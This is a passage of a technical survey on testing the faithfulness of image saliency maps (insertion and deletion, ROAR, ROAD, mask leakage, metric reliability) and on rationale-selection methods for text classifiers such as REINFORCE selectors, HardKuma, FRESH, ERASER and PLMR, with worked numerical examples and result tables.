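A fairer test keeps only the heat map's highest-ranked patches, up to the area of the mask. Suppose a second heat map ranks the ear and the lawn highest, and those two patches alone give a probability of 0.55. Both selections cover 40% of the image, but the mask retains 0.80/0.90, or 89%, of the predicted probability, while the heat map retains 61%. The comparison takes two runs of the classifier and doesn't require ranking the patches inside the mask.

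In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) cut every map at nine fixed areas, from the top 10% of pixels to the top 90%. They criticise an earlier measure for using a threshold that assumed maps contain many zeros. Dense maps have few, so the test could remove very different amounts from different maps. They also score maps for comparative questions, such as why a network answered "sports car" and not "convertible", by tracking the difference between the two probabilities as they remove pixels.

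Another way to compare a map and a mask is to plot how much of the prediction remains against how much of the image is kept. A heat map gives a curve, a discrete mask gives a point, and a mask method with an adjustable size gives several points. A point above the curve means the mask preserves more of the prediction than the map does at that size. A second plot, with the selected pixels hidden instead of kept, would test whether those pixels are necessary for the prediction. Text researchers use a similar pair of scores for rationales.

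Even at equal area, each mask taken from a heat map has to contain all the smaller ones, while separately optimised masks don't. Suppose patch A alone gives a probability of 0.5, B or C alone gives 0.1, B and C together give 0.9, and A with either of them gives 0.55. The best single patch is A and the best pair is {B, C}. No ranking can produce both, because if A is ranked first, the top two patches must include A. Methods that optimise a new mask for each area, such as extremal perturbations, can therefore score higher than any heat map on this plot. This is an advantage for finding the smallest sufficient subset, but it doesn't mean that the heat map's scores for the patches are wrong.

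### Lost evidence or a strange picture?

Masked pictures are unlike the training images, which can lower the deletion score even if the hidden pixels didn't matter. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on such pictures reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the evidence for the class, and most of the drop came from the unfamiliar input.

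Their test, *ROAR* (remove and retrain), adds this training step:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image with the original classifier.
2. Replace the top 10% of pixels in every image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat with the top 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

A larger drop in accuracy means a better map. Hooker and colleagues tested this measure on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, using the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell early without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed level until all twelve uninformative inputs had been removed.

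On ImageNet and two other photograph collections, plain gradients, integrated gradients and a third basic method did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad's averaged maps did worse than a single map, but maps squared before averaging did much better than random. The experiment required 1,350 networks, five for each combination of 18 methods, five levels of removal and three datasets.

ROAR tests a map of one classifier by training another. In the OR example, a classifier might use only patch A although patch B carries the same information. Deleting A would remove the evidence that classifier uses, but the new network would learn to use B, so its accuracy wouldn't fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest testing many levels of removal, since accuracy should drop sharply once all the redundant inputs are gone.

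They also give a rule for built-in masks. If a model ignores some inputs by design, those inputs should be hidden before retraining starts. For P2P, this would mean blacking out the superpixels its selector discarded, so that the new network can't learn from them.

### Information in the shape of the hole

Retraining creates a further problem, mask leakage. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that predicts whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR removes the object. The retrained network then predicts "left" whenever the hole is on the left. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the good map a bad score.

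They separate the two sources of information with an identity. Let C be the class, M the mask, x′ the altered image, and I the mutual information, which is how many bits one quantity reveals about another:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right, which the test should measure, is the information the pixels give about the class once the mask is known. The second term is the information the mask gives by itself, and the third is the part of the mask's information that cannot be recovered from the altered image.

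In the left-or-right example, both answers are equally likely and the mask reveals the class completely, so I(C; M) is 1 bit and the pixels add nothing. If the hole is plain grey, the image shows exactly where the mask is, so the third term is 0 and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the filling hid the hole perfectly, the third term would be 1 and the total would be 0, which is correct because the object is gone.

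Rong and colleagues measured how much class information the masks themselves carry by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks alone, without any pixel values. With one method's masks, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. EVAL-X avoids rewarding class information carried by the mask's shape by training its classifier on randomly masked images.

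Their remedy, *noisy linear imputation*, makes the missing pixels hard to detect. It sets each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If the direct neighbours are all 120 and the diagonal ones all 60, the missing pixel becomes 80 + 20 = 100. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, their equations depend on one another, so the software solves them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the exact averages.

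This filling made the MoRF and LeRF tests agree much better. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by each test and compared the two rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
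| MoRF, with and without retraining | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| LeRF, with and without retraining | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining now changed the ranking of methods so little that the resulting test, *ROAD* (remove and debias), omits it. ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one method, while ROAR took 65 minutes.

Among four versions of integrated gradients, the SmoothGrad version came last under MoRF with a fixed colour, in line with its poor results in the ROAR experiments, but first under both orders with noisy linear imputation. Earlier advice against SmoothGrad may therefore have been partly due to the revealing shapes of its masks.

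### Blurring a map improves its score

ROAD doesn't fully remove the influence of a mask's shape. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, updated in a 2026 workshop version), Song, Cha and Seo blurred finished attribution maps. Blurring uses neither the classifier nor the photograph, so it can't add information about what the classifier does. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78. Taking the maximum over neighbouring values improved the results in 74 and 76 comparisons, respectively.

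Blurred maps produce large connected holes, which destroy more of a photograph than scattered ones. On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, Song and colleagues removed half of each image at random and retrained. Accuracy was 71.0% when the missing pixels were scattered and 28.2% when they formed a single rectangle. The random rectangle would score as the far better explanation under ROAR, although neither choice of pixels depends on the classifier.

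The same bias probably affects comparisons between maps and masks. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a ROAR test on CIFAR-10 in which extremal perturbations and Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method. The paper attributes this to their smoothness, and smoothing its own maps closed the gap. Masks made of superpixels or large patches would have a similar advantage over a fine-grained heat map. A useful control would be to move each mask to a random place in the image, score it again, and credit the method only with the difference between the two scores.

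Song and colleagues also prove that a map can improve its ROAR score while losing all its information about the model. In their example, an image has two random pixels and the label equals the first. A map that shows which pixel a model treats as important will sometimes point to the second. When it does, ROAR removes the second pixel, and the retrained network still gets every answer right using the first. A fixed map that always points to the first pixel describes the data regardless of what the model does, but it scores better because removing that pixel leaves the retrained network guessing.

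### How reliable are the scores?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) used a method from psychology for checking whether different examiners would rank the same candidates alike. They treated each photograph as an examiner and ranked the explanation methods by their scores on it. *Krippendorff's alpha* measures how well these rankings agree. It is 1 if they are all the same and 0 if they agree no more than by chance. Rankings with an alpha below 0.65 usually count as unreliable.

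The highest alpha for four attribution methods and an edge detector on CIFAR-10 was 0.48. It fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, whose rank varied less from photograph to photograph than the ranks of the attribution methods. The method with the best average score may therefore be a poor choice for a particular photograph.

The metrics also gave inconsistent results. One metric removes single pixels and measures how well the effect matches the map's score. Its correlation with the MoRF score was between 0.00 and 0.34, depending on the attribution method. Under LeRF, the edge detector was among the two best methods, although it never uses the classifier. It gives low scores to flat areas, and replacing a flat area with the average colour removes little that the classifier needs. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one small network and present their results as a warning about what can happen,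 not as a general estimate.

Newer work has reduced the disagreement but not ended it. *AIM: Adversarial Information Masking for Faithfulness Evaluation of Saliency Maps* (Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026) replaces pixels with those from an adversarial copy of the photograph, made with small changes that raise the classifier's error. This method is unrelated to the AIM classifier described earlier. The paper compares this filling with zeros and with ROAD's interpolation, using three networks on each of three image datasets. The MoRF and LeRF rankings agreed with each other most under the adversarial filling in five of the nine cases and under interpolation in the other four. With zeros, the correlation between the rankings was negative in six cases.

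The adversarial filling led on brain scans, and interpolation led on ImageNet. A smoothed version of Grad-CAM won with the adversarial filling, while Grad-CAM itself won with the other two, but the leading methods were so close that this change means little. Elisha and colleagues report that their own trends stayed the same with black, blur, noise and other replacement values, so the problem may be less serious when methods differ clearly.

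Adversarial pixels push the classifier towards a wrong answer, so a large drop may show that a region is easy to attack, even if the classifier didn't rely on it much in the original photograph. *F-Fidelity* (2025) instead fine-tunes the classifier with random masking before testing the explanations.

Random maps should score the same under MoRF and LeRF. On images, the average gap between the two scores was 0.000 with the adversarial filling, −0.001 with zeros and 0.022 with interpolation. This check isn't enough to determine which filling is best, because zeros passed it almost perfectly but still gave contradictory rankings of the real methods.

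### Training a network to rank

Insertion and deletion depend only on the order of the pixels, so a network can learn to produce a good order. AHA, the method of Schinagl and colleagues, trains an explainer network that outputs a map for any photograph. Its loss is the deletion score minus the insertion score. This loss is hard to train on because sorting has no useful gradient. A small change in a pixel's score usually leaves the order unchanged.

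AHA therefore replaces the sorted order with a table of soft assignments, in which every row and column adds up to 1. With three regions, the table might be:

| | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second place | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Third place | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Adding the first two rows gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the soft mask for the top two regions. The frozen classifier runs on images masked this way, and the gradient flows back to the explainer. Training ranks the cells of a grid whose size and position change at random, because ranking single pixels would let the explainer exploit the classifier's weaknesses. The final test uses hard masks, so the method has the same mismatch between training and use as other relaxations.

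On ViT-B/16 and 50,000 ImageNet photographs, AHA scored 0.138 on deletion and 0.611 on insertion, averaged over black, grey and blurred replacements. The strongest competitor, TIS, which removes groups of a transformer's tokens, scored 0.142 and 0.638. Three extra gradient steps on each photograph improved AHA's scores to 0.121 and 0.649. AHA took 0.016 seconds per photograph without those steps and 0.55 with them, compared with 1.2 for TIS and 13.6 for MDA. But AHA needs about 4.5 hours of training on four GPUs for each new classifier.

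A method that trains on a test should do well on it, so Schinagl and colleagues added two other tests. *MAS* accounts for the map's magnitudes. The table shows the gap between the favourable and unfavourable scores on 5,000 photographs, without extra steps, and a larger gap is better.

| Test | AHA | MDA | TIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion minus deletion | 0.716 | 0.624 | 0.565 |
| ROAD, LeRF minus MoRF | 0.555 | 0.498 | 0.543 |
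| MAS, insertion minus deletion | 0.471 | 0.497 | 0.230 |

The three methods rank in a different order on each test. AHA still ranks first under ROAD, which is good evidence that it learned more than the quirks of its own training objective. But its lead over TIS shrinks from 0.151 to 0.012, and MDA ranks above it when magnitudes affect the score.

### Overlap with the object

Schinagl and colleagues also compare their maps with hand-drawn object outlines. The overlap (shared area divided by combined area) was 0.667 for AHA and 0.702 for MDA on a related transformer. They take this as confirmation that the maps aren't an artefact of training on insertion and deletion.

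Elisha and colleagues class overlap measures under localisation, separately from faithfulness. A program that traced objects without running the classifier would score very well, so overlap is a measure of plausibility. AHA's explainer starts from a pretrained DINOv3, and some of its neat outlines may come from that network.

Another experiment by Schinagl and colleagues shows how scoring by overlap can give a better explanation a lower score. They fine-tuned a classifier on photographs in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle, and its accuracy on such photographs rose to 100%. AHA's explainer, trained with the original classifier, at first highlighted the usual features of the class. After up to five gradient steps with the new classifier, its map had moved towards the circle. If the circle lies outside the sunglasses, the map's overlap with their outline falls as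 the map becomes more faithful.

Overlap with the circle would be a better test here, because the researchers planted that evidence themselves. They would still have to check that the classifier relies on it, for example by removing the circle and measuring how often the predicted label changes.

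## How do text models select rationales?

Text researchers have worked on discrete selection since 2016. Their usual design pairs a selector with a predictor, as P2P does, but keeps words instead of superpixels, and these words are the rationale.

### Short, sufficient and unbroken

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced the design with beer reviews. Reviewers had rated each beer's appearance, smell and palate. The model had to predict one of these ratings and show the words behind it, although nobody had marked any rationales for it to learn from. With zₜ = 1 for a kept word and 0 for a dropped one, training minimises

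cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁·Σzₜ + λ₂·Σ|zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The first term is the prediction loss. The second adds a penalty for every kept word. The third adds a penalty for every switch between keeping and dropping, so a phrase is penalized less than the same number of scattered words. For images, the total variation penalty likewise discourages scattered selections in two dimensions.

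As an example, we use the review "this beer has a lovely amber colour but smells of cardboard", which has an appearance rating of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. We set λ₁ to 0.01 and λ₂ to 0.02, the same two-to-one ratio that Lei and colleagues used, and assume the predictor gives the ratings in the second column.

| Words kept | Predicted rating | Squared error | Word penalty | Break penalty | Cost |
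|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all eleven | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.12 |
| lovely amber colour | 0.9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| lovely, colour | 0.9 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| lovely | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| none | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

The full phrase has the lowest cost. Without the break penalty, "lovely" and "colour" would win, because "amber" adds nothing to the prediction.

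Lei and colleagues tested the rationales on 994 reviews in which people had labelled each sentence by topic. With 7% to 14% of the words kept, precision, the share of kept words that come from sentences on the right topic, was 96.3% for appearance, 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. Picking the same share of words by soft attention weights gave precisions of 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3%.

This score measures whether the selector chose words about the right topic. A rationale of "the colour is" would score 100% but contain no information about the rating. The ratings in the full dataset are also strongly correlated, so a model could predict the appearance rating from words about taste, and a faithful rationale would then score badly. Lei and colleagues avoided much of this by training on reviews whose ratings were less correlated.

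### Why training is noisy

The average review has 145 words, which allows about 10^43 selections. Lei and colleagues therefore draw a few selections at random and estimate the gradient from them, using a *score-function gradient*, also known as *REINFORCE*:

gradient = E[ cost(z) · ∂ log p(z) / ∂θ ]

Here p(z) is the probability that the selector draws selection z, and θ are the selector's weights. The formula uses only the loss for each draw, so it works even though the predictor can't process a partly selected word.

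Suppose the selector is deciding whether to keep a single word, and keeps it with probability θ = 0.5. The cost is 0.07 with the word and 0.10 without it. The true gradient is the difference, −0.03, so training should raise θ. A draw that keeps the word gives a gradient estimate of 0.07 × 2 = 0.14, and a draw that drops it gives 0.10 × (−2) = −0.20. These average −0.03, so the estimate is unbiased, unlike the straight-through gradient. But each individual estimate is several times too large in magnitude, and half of them push θ the wrong way.

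Subtracting the average cost, 0.085, from both costs would give −0.03 on every draw. Lei and colleagues suggest corrections of this kind, and INVASE's third network serves the same purpose. However, the selector makes random choices about all 145 words at once, so the cost used to train its choice about one word also depends on its choices about the other 144.

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain et al., 2020) measured the effect by training the method with five random seeds. The method had to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative using 20% of the words. Its F1 score averaged 0.74 but ranged from 0.47 to 0.84, compared with 0.90 for a classifier given the full text.

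### Exact zeros from a continuous draw

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replace the coin flip with a variable called *HardKuma*. The selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b, for each word. The mask value then takes three steps, starting from a random number u between 0 and 1:

1. Compute k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a), which follows a bell-shaped, sloping or U-shaped distribution between 0 and 1, depending on a and b. This is the *Kumaraswamy* distribution.
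2. Stretch it to t = −0.1 + 1.2k.
3. Set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1.

With a = b = 0.5, a draw of u = 0.05 gives t = −0.09 and a mask value of exactly 0. A draw of u = 0.5 gives a mask value of 0.575, and u = 0.9 gives exactly 1. About 16% of draws give exactly 0, 21% give exactly 1, and the rest fall in between. As with Gumbel-Softmax, the gradient can pass through the formula, so training doesn't need REINFORCE.

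HardKuma's size penalty is the expected number of words with a mask value above 0, which has an exact formula. A word at 0.1 counts as much as a word at 1, so dimming a word doesn't lower the penalty, though it would lower an L1 penalty. Training automatically adjusts the penalty's weight to bring the selection to a chosen share of the text. But HardKuma isn't strictly discrete. If an intermediate value is the most likely outcome for a word, the predictor receives that word dimmed, even at test time.

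On film-review sentences labelled with five levels of sentiment, HardKuma reached 45.84% accuracy using about 40% of the words. The REINFORCE method reached 42.22%, and a classifier that used the full text reached 47.4%. HardKuma mostly dropped neutral words. On the beer reviews, it raised precision for palate from 80.5% to 89.8% with rationales of the same length.

These gains didn't hold with a different network. When Jain and colleagues combined HardKuma with BERT, a pretrained transformer, it scored 0.60 on the two-class film sentences, compared with 0.74 for REINFORCE. They suggest that setting word vectors to zero can disrupt a transformer if its lower layers aren't being retrained. They also searched for good settings for REINFORCE but not for HardKuma, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

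### The dispute over attention weights

Many text models already contain something like a soft map. An *attention* layer gives each position in the text a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the vectors at those positions. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heat map over the words.

But the vector at a position doesn't represent only the word at that position. As Jain and colleagues point out, earlier layers may have mixed in information from any other word. In "the film was awful", the vector at "was" may already carry the meaning of "awful". In the extreme case, both positions hold the same vector h, and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same result as weights of 0.1 and 0.9:

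0.9h + 0.1h = 0.1h + 0.9h = h

The two heat maps would highlight different words although the model's output was identical.

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that attention weights often disagree with gradient-based scores and that very different weights can produce the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that year that this conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, and that plausibility and faithfulness need separate tests. They added that a model learns its attention together with its other weights, so swapping in different attention afterwards doesn't show that the learned attention is meaningless. Their reply weakens the general case against attention but doesn't show that any particular attention map is faithful.

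### FRESH

The four researchers then worked together on *FRESH*, the method in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, which doesn't need the attention weights to be faithful. It has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on full texts and use its attention weights or gradients to score every word.
2. Keep the k words with the highest scores, or the unbroken stretch of k words with the highest total.
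3. Train a second classifier that only ever receives the kept words.

Suppose the scores for "a dull plot but superb acting" are 0.02, 0.25, 0.08, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.20, and k is 2. The two highest-scoring words are "dull" and "superb", which express opposite sentiments, while the highest-scoring pair of adjacent words is "superb acting". The second classifier therefore receives different words depending on how FRESH converts the soft scores into a discrete selection.

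The table gives average F1 scores, using whichever of the two selection rules did better. All the methods used BERT or a close relative.

| Dataset (share kept) | Full text | REINFORCE | HardKuma | FRESH, gradients | FRESH, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences (20%) | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| News topics (20%) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Medical trials (10%) | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
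| Film reviews (30%) | 0.95 | 0.87 | – | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Reading questions (20%) | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The better version of FRESH beats REINFORCE on four of the five datasets. Its scores also vary less; with attention, they ranged only from 0.80 to 0.82 on the film sentences.

FRESH explains only the second classifier, since the first may have used words that aren't in the rationale. Jain and colleagues also acknowledge that FRESH can't show why it chose a snippet or how the second classifier uses it. Because the first classifier's scores depend on the full text, the choice of words could carry information about the label. For example, if commas scored higher in negative reviews, the second classifier could learn that pattern. FRESH doesn't reinforce such patterns, though, because the first classifier isn't trained on the second one's results.

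Jain and colleagues also asked people to classify 100 film reviews from the rationales. People were right 92% of the time with unbroken stretches from FRESH and 87% with scattered words. But they were right 84% of the time with randomly chosen stretches of the same length, so readers can tell the verdict from almost any long passage of a film review. On the reading questions, which require particular facts, people were right 69% of the time with unbroken stretches from FRESH and 65% with random ones. These results are modest evidence that FRESH picks good passages for people, although people clearly found unbroken text easier to read.

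### ERASER's scores

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) introduced *ERASER*, a collection of seven text datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label. They regard hard selection as faithful "by construction", because anyone can see which snippets the predictor received. They therefore scored hard selectors only on accuracy and agreement with people, and tested faithfulness only for soft scores. They note in a footnote that treating hard selection as faithful assumes the selector and predictor are independent.

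Their two measures of faithfulness resemble the insertion and deletion tests for images. With m as the probability of the label that the model predicts from the full text x, and r as the rationale,

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive, the rationale alone 0.85, and the review without the rationale 0.30. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. A good rationale has a *low* sufficiency score because the score measures how much probability is lost. For soft scores, DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

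The table shows two of the datasets. For the sentence pairs, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts the other. Agreement measures how well the ranking of words matches the evidence that people marked, and higher is better.

| Scores from | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement | Sentence pairs: comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
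| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 | 0.105 | 0.583 | 0.395 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 | 0.180 | 0.472 | 0.416 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 | 0.437 | 0.389 | 0.513 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 | 0.081 | 0.487 | 0.357 |

Attention agreed best with people on five of the seven datasets, but it was less comprehensive than gradients and LIME on all seven. On the sentence pairs, its sufficiency was worse than random scores'. These results support the view that attention maps are often more plausible than faithful. LIME's lead is harder to interpret, because LIME computes its scores by removing words, much as the test does. The texts with missing words are also unlike the training texts, a problem that ROAR and ROAD address for images.

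Hard selectors have no such scores in ERASER, but the agreement figures give reason for doubt. When the REINFORCE method was trained without human-marked evidence, its selections had no measurable overlap with the evidence people marked on five of the seven datasets. On one of these, a fact-checking dataset, it still reached an F1 score of 0.718 on the labels, so its correct answers didn't come from the passages that people considered relevant.

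### A code made of words

A selector that can predict the label can encode it in meaningless words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a selector that keeps only the first word of a negative text and the last word of a positive one. The rationale is short, unbroken and sufficient, but it doesn't explain why the text is negative or positive. This is the text version of the one-pixel code that Jethani and colleagues' lemma predicts.

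Yu and colleagues call this *degeneration*. Their remedy is a third network, the *complement predictor*, which learns to predict the label from the discarded words. The selector's cost then includes an additional penalty:

max(L − Lᶜ + h, 0)

L is the predictor's loss, Lᶜ is the complement predictor's loss, and h is the gap the selector should keep between them. With h = 0.5 and a loss of 0.2 for both networks, the penalty is 0.5. If the selector moves the useful words into the rationale and Lᶜ rises to 0.9, the penalty drops to zero.

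In the example with the first and last words, nearly all the evidence is in the discarded words, so Lᶜ is low and the selector is penalized. The complement predictor can also detect which word is missing, so a code based only on position helps both networks and can't create a gap between their losses.

Yu and colleagues also tested a selector that predicts the label from the full text, then uses that prediction to choose words. This makes codes easier to learn. They trained it on the parts of beer reviews about appearance, and it kept about eight words from each. When training didn't include a complement predictor, they trained a separate classifier on the discarded words afterwards. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

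| Selector | From kept words | From discarded words |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| The same, with complement predictor | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Label first | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Label first, with complement predictor | 85.3 | 73.6 |

The label-first selector nearly matched the 87.1% accuracy of a classifier that read the full text. But the discarded words were almost as informative as the kept ones, so the selector had left out most of the evidence. On full beer reviews with 10% of the words kept, its precision was 68.4%. Adding the complement predictor raised precision to 85.7% and lowered accuracy by only about one point.

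This remedy is only partial, because accuracy from the discarded words was still 73.6%, well above the 51.3% that the complement predictor reached when the selector kept every word. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since eight words may not hold all the evidence. People shown only the discarded words said they lacked enough information in 54.0% of cases, compared with 43.5% for the method of Lei and colleagues. The complement predictor also doesn't stop a selector from picking a label first and then the words that most strongly support it. Such a rationale contains real evidence but may overstate it, like the maps for a chosen label in *Don't be fooled*.

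### Selection in pretrained language models

Text models selected worse rationales when a pretrained network replaced a small one, although this change usually improves a text model. In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan and Yu (2025) compared rationales with the words that people had marked as describing a beer's smell. The method of Lei and colleagues had an F1 score of 41.8 with a GRU, a small network that processes words in order, and 32.0 with the pretrained network BERT. Yuan and Yu also compared four later methods, and the three they tested with both networks did worse with BERT too.

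Yuan and Yu trace the problem to the same mixing between words that complicates attention maps. They found that the vectors within a sentence are far more alike after the last layer than after earlier ones. This makes it hard for the selector to tell "citrus" from the comma next to it, while the predictor is powerful enough to learn from whatever the selector keeps.

A review counted as a complete failure if the label was right, the rationale included at most 20% of the words people had marked, and at least 30% of the rationale was punctuation, articles, prepositions, pronouns or conjunctions. With BERT, 47.7% of the test reviews met all three conditions. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because such words make up a large part of ordinary English and a random selection would often reach 30%. Raising the 30% threshold to 50% reduced the failure rate to 12.4%.

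Their method, *PLMR*, divides one pretrained model between the two tasks. In a twelve-layer BERT, the first seven layers, where the words' vectors still differ, select words, and the remaining five predict the label. The last two selecting layers discard words in stages, which gives irrelevant words less chance to mix with the others. During training, the predictor also learns from the full text, and a further term penalises it if it predicts worse from the rationale than from the full text. The table gives F1 scores for agreement with human-marked words when each method keeps 10% of the text. CR, which is based on causal reasoning, was the best earlier method with BERT.

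| Method, all with BERT | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 25.2 | 32.0 | 29.7 |
| CR | 39.0 | 49.1 | 38.1 |
| PLMR without full-text training | 55.0 | 59.5 | 47.1 |
| PLMR | 56.8 | 64.0 | 50.2 |

Most of the improvement remains without the full-text training, so it seems to come from selecting in the middle layers. PLMR also beat the best methods with a GRU, though by less. Its F1 score for appearance was 70.0 in that comparison and 56.8 in the other, at about the same length. The experimental set-up can therefore matter nearly as much as the method.

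Higher agreement with people is evidence that PLMR's rationales are plausible. Whether they are faithful depends on what the predictor, which consists of the model's later layers, receives as input. Yuan and Yu state that it uses only the rationale, but in their formulas its input is the masked words in one place and the selector's internal vectors in another. If it receives the internal vectors of the kept words, those vectors already contain information from the discarded words, as with the late masks that Aniraj and colleagues tested. Replacing the discarded words and rerunning the model with the same selection would show whether they still affect the label.

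### A classifier that keeps the whole text

In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) replace the separate selector and predictor with a single transformer. It classifies the full text and, in the same pass, produces a soft mask for each possible label. They object that when the two are separate, a "dominant selector" may make the decision itself and pass it to the predictor, and they consider the complement predictor only a partial solution.

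To train the masks, the method blends each word's vector with that of an empty filler word, producing one text that keeps what the mask highlights and another that keeps the rest. Both go back through the same classifier. The loss is lower when the classifier predicts the correct label from the highlighted text and gives that label a probability below a small limit for the rest. Because the mask is soft, the gradient can pass through every step without random sampling. The classifier trains only on unaltered text, so it can't learn a code from the masks, and the masks shouldn't reduce its accuracy.

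The masks also favour phrases by design. Each word i has a weight wᵢ and a reach σᵢ, and the mask value at word j is

mⱼ = sigmoid( Σᵢ wᵢ · exp(−d(i, j)² / σᵢ) )

where d is the distance between the two words and the sigmoid converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A word with a weight of 4 and a reach of 4 adds 3.1 to its neighbour and 1.5 to the next word along. If each of those words has a weight of −2 and almost no reach, their mask values are 0.75 and 0.37, compared with 0.12 if they stood alone. A strong word therefore pulls its neighbours into the rationale.

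Brinner and Zarrieß tested the method on film reviews and on abstracts from invasion biology, where a paper can address several hypotheses and so needs a separate rationale for each. They report that the method agrees better with human-marked evidence than any earlier method and is highly faithful. The reach parameter probably contributes to the agreement, because people tend to mark whole phrases whether or not the classifier uses every word in them.

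This design solves the problem of codes by giving the classifier every word, but there is then no guarantee that the classifier ignored the unselected words, which was the appeal of hard selection. The mask's faithfulness again depends on tests such as sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which run the classifier on altered texts that it wasn't trained on.

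## What carries over from words to pixels?

Researchers usually test a selection method on either text or images, so it's hard to tell which results depend on the kind of input. Three methods allow a more direct comparison. MaRC and N2R apply the same objective to both text and images, and Vision DiffMask adapts a text method to vision transformers.

### One objective for reviews and photographs

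MaRC is a post hoc method with the same feature as Brinner and Zarrieß's later self-training method: a strong word pulls its neighbours into the rationale. Brinner and Zarrieß, in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025, first published in 2023), use it to explain a BERT text classifier and two image classifiers, ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16. For each input, gradient descent searches for a soft mask m that minimises

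−log f(kept) + log f(rest) + a·average(m)² − c·average(log σ)

Here f is the probability of the label, "kept" is the input under the mask, and "rest" is the input under the inverted mask. The first term makes the selection sufficient, and the second makes it comprehensive in ERASER's sense. The last two make it compact by keeping the mask small and rewarding a long reach σ, which gives neighbours similar values.

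Suppose a film review contains "superb acting" and "a moving story", and either phrase is enough for a 95% probability of "positive". If the mask keeps only the first phrase, the first two terms sum to −log 0.95 + log 0.95 = 0. If both phrases together give 98% and the rest of the review gives 50%, keeping both lowers the sum to −log 0.98 + log 0.5 = −0.67. The mask therefore includes the second phrase unless the added size penalty outweighs this reduction.

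The objective worked on both text and images, but with different settings. For text, the replacement value was the *padding token*, a filler that brings short texts up to a standard length. For ResNet-101, MaRC averaged the objective over three replacement colours, which were black, white and the dataset's mean colour. For ViT-B/16, it used a blurred copy of the photograph, because plain colours often seemed to push the transformer towards particular classes. Images needed an extra smoothness penalty, and random noise during the search helped only on text.

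The table shows the results on film reviews from ERASER. Word F1 and passage F1 measure agreement with people, and a passage counts as found if its overlap with a selected passage is above 0.5. As in ERASER, lower sufficiency scores are better.

| Method | Word F1 | Passage F1 | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.473 | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| Occlusion, five tokens at a time | 0.432 | 0.125 | 0.022 | 0.415 |
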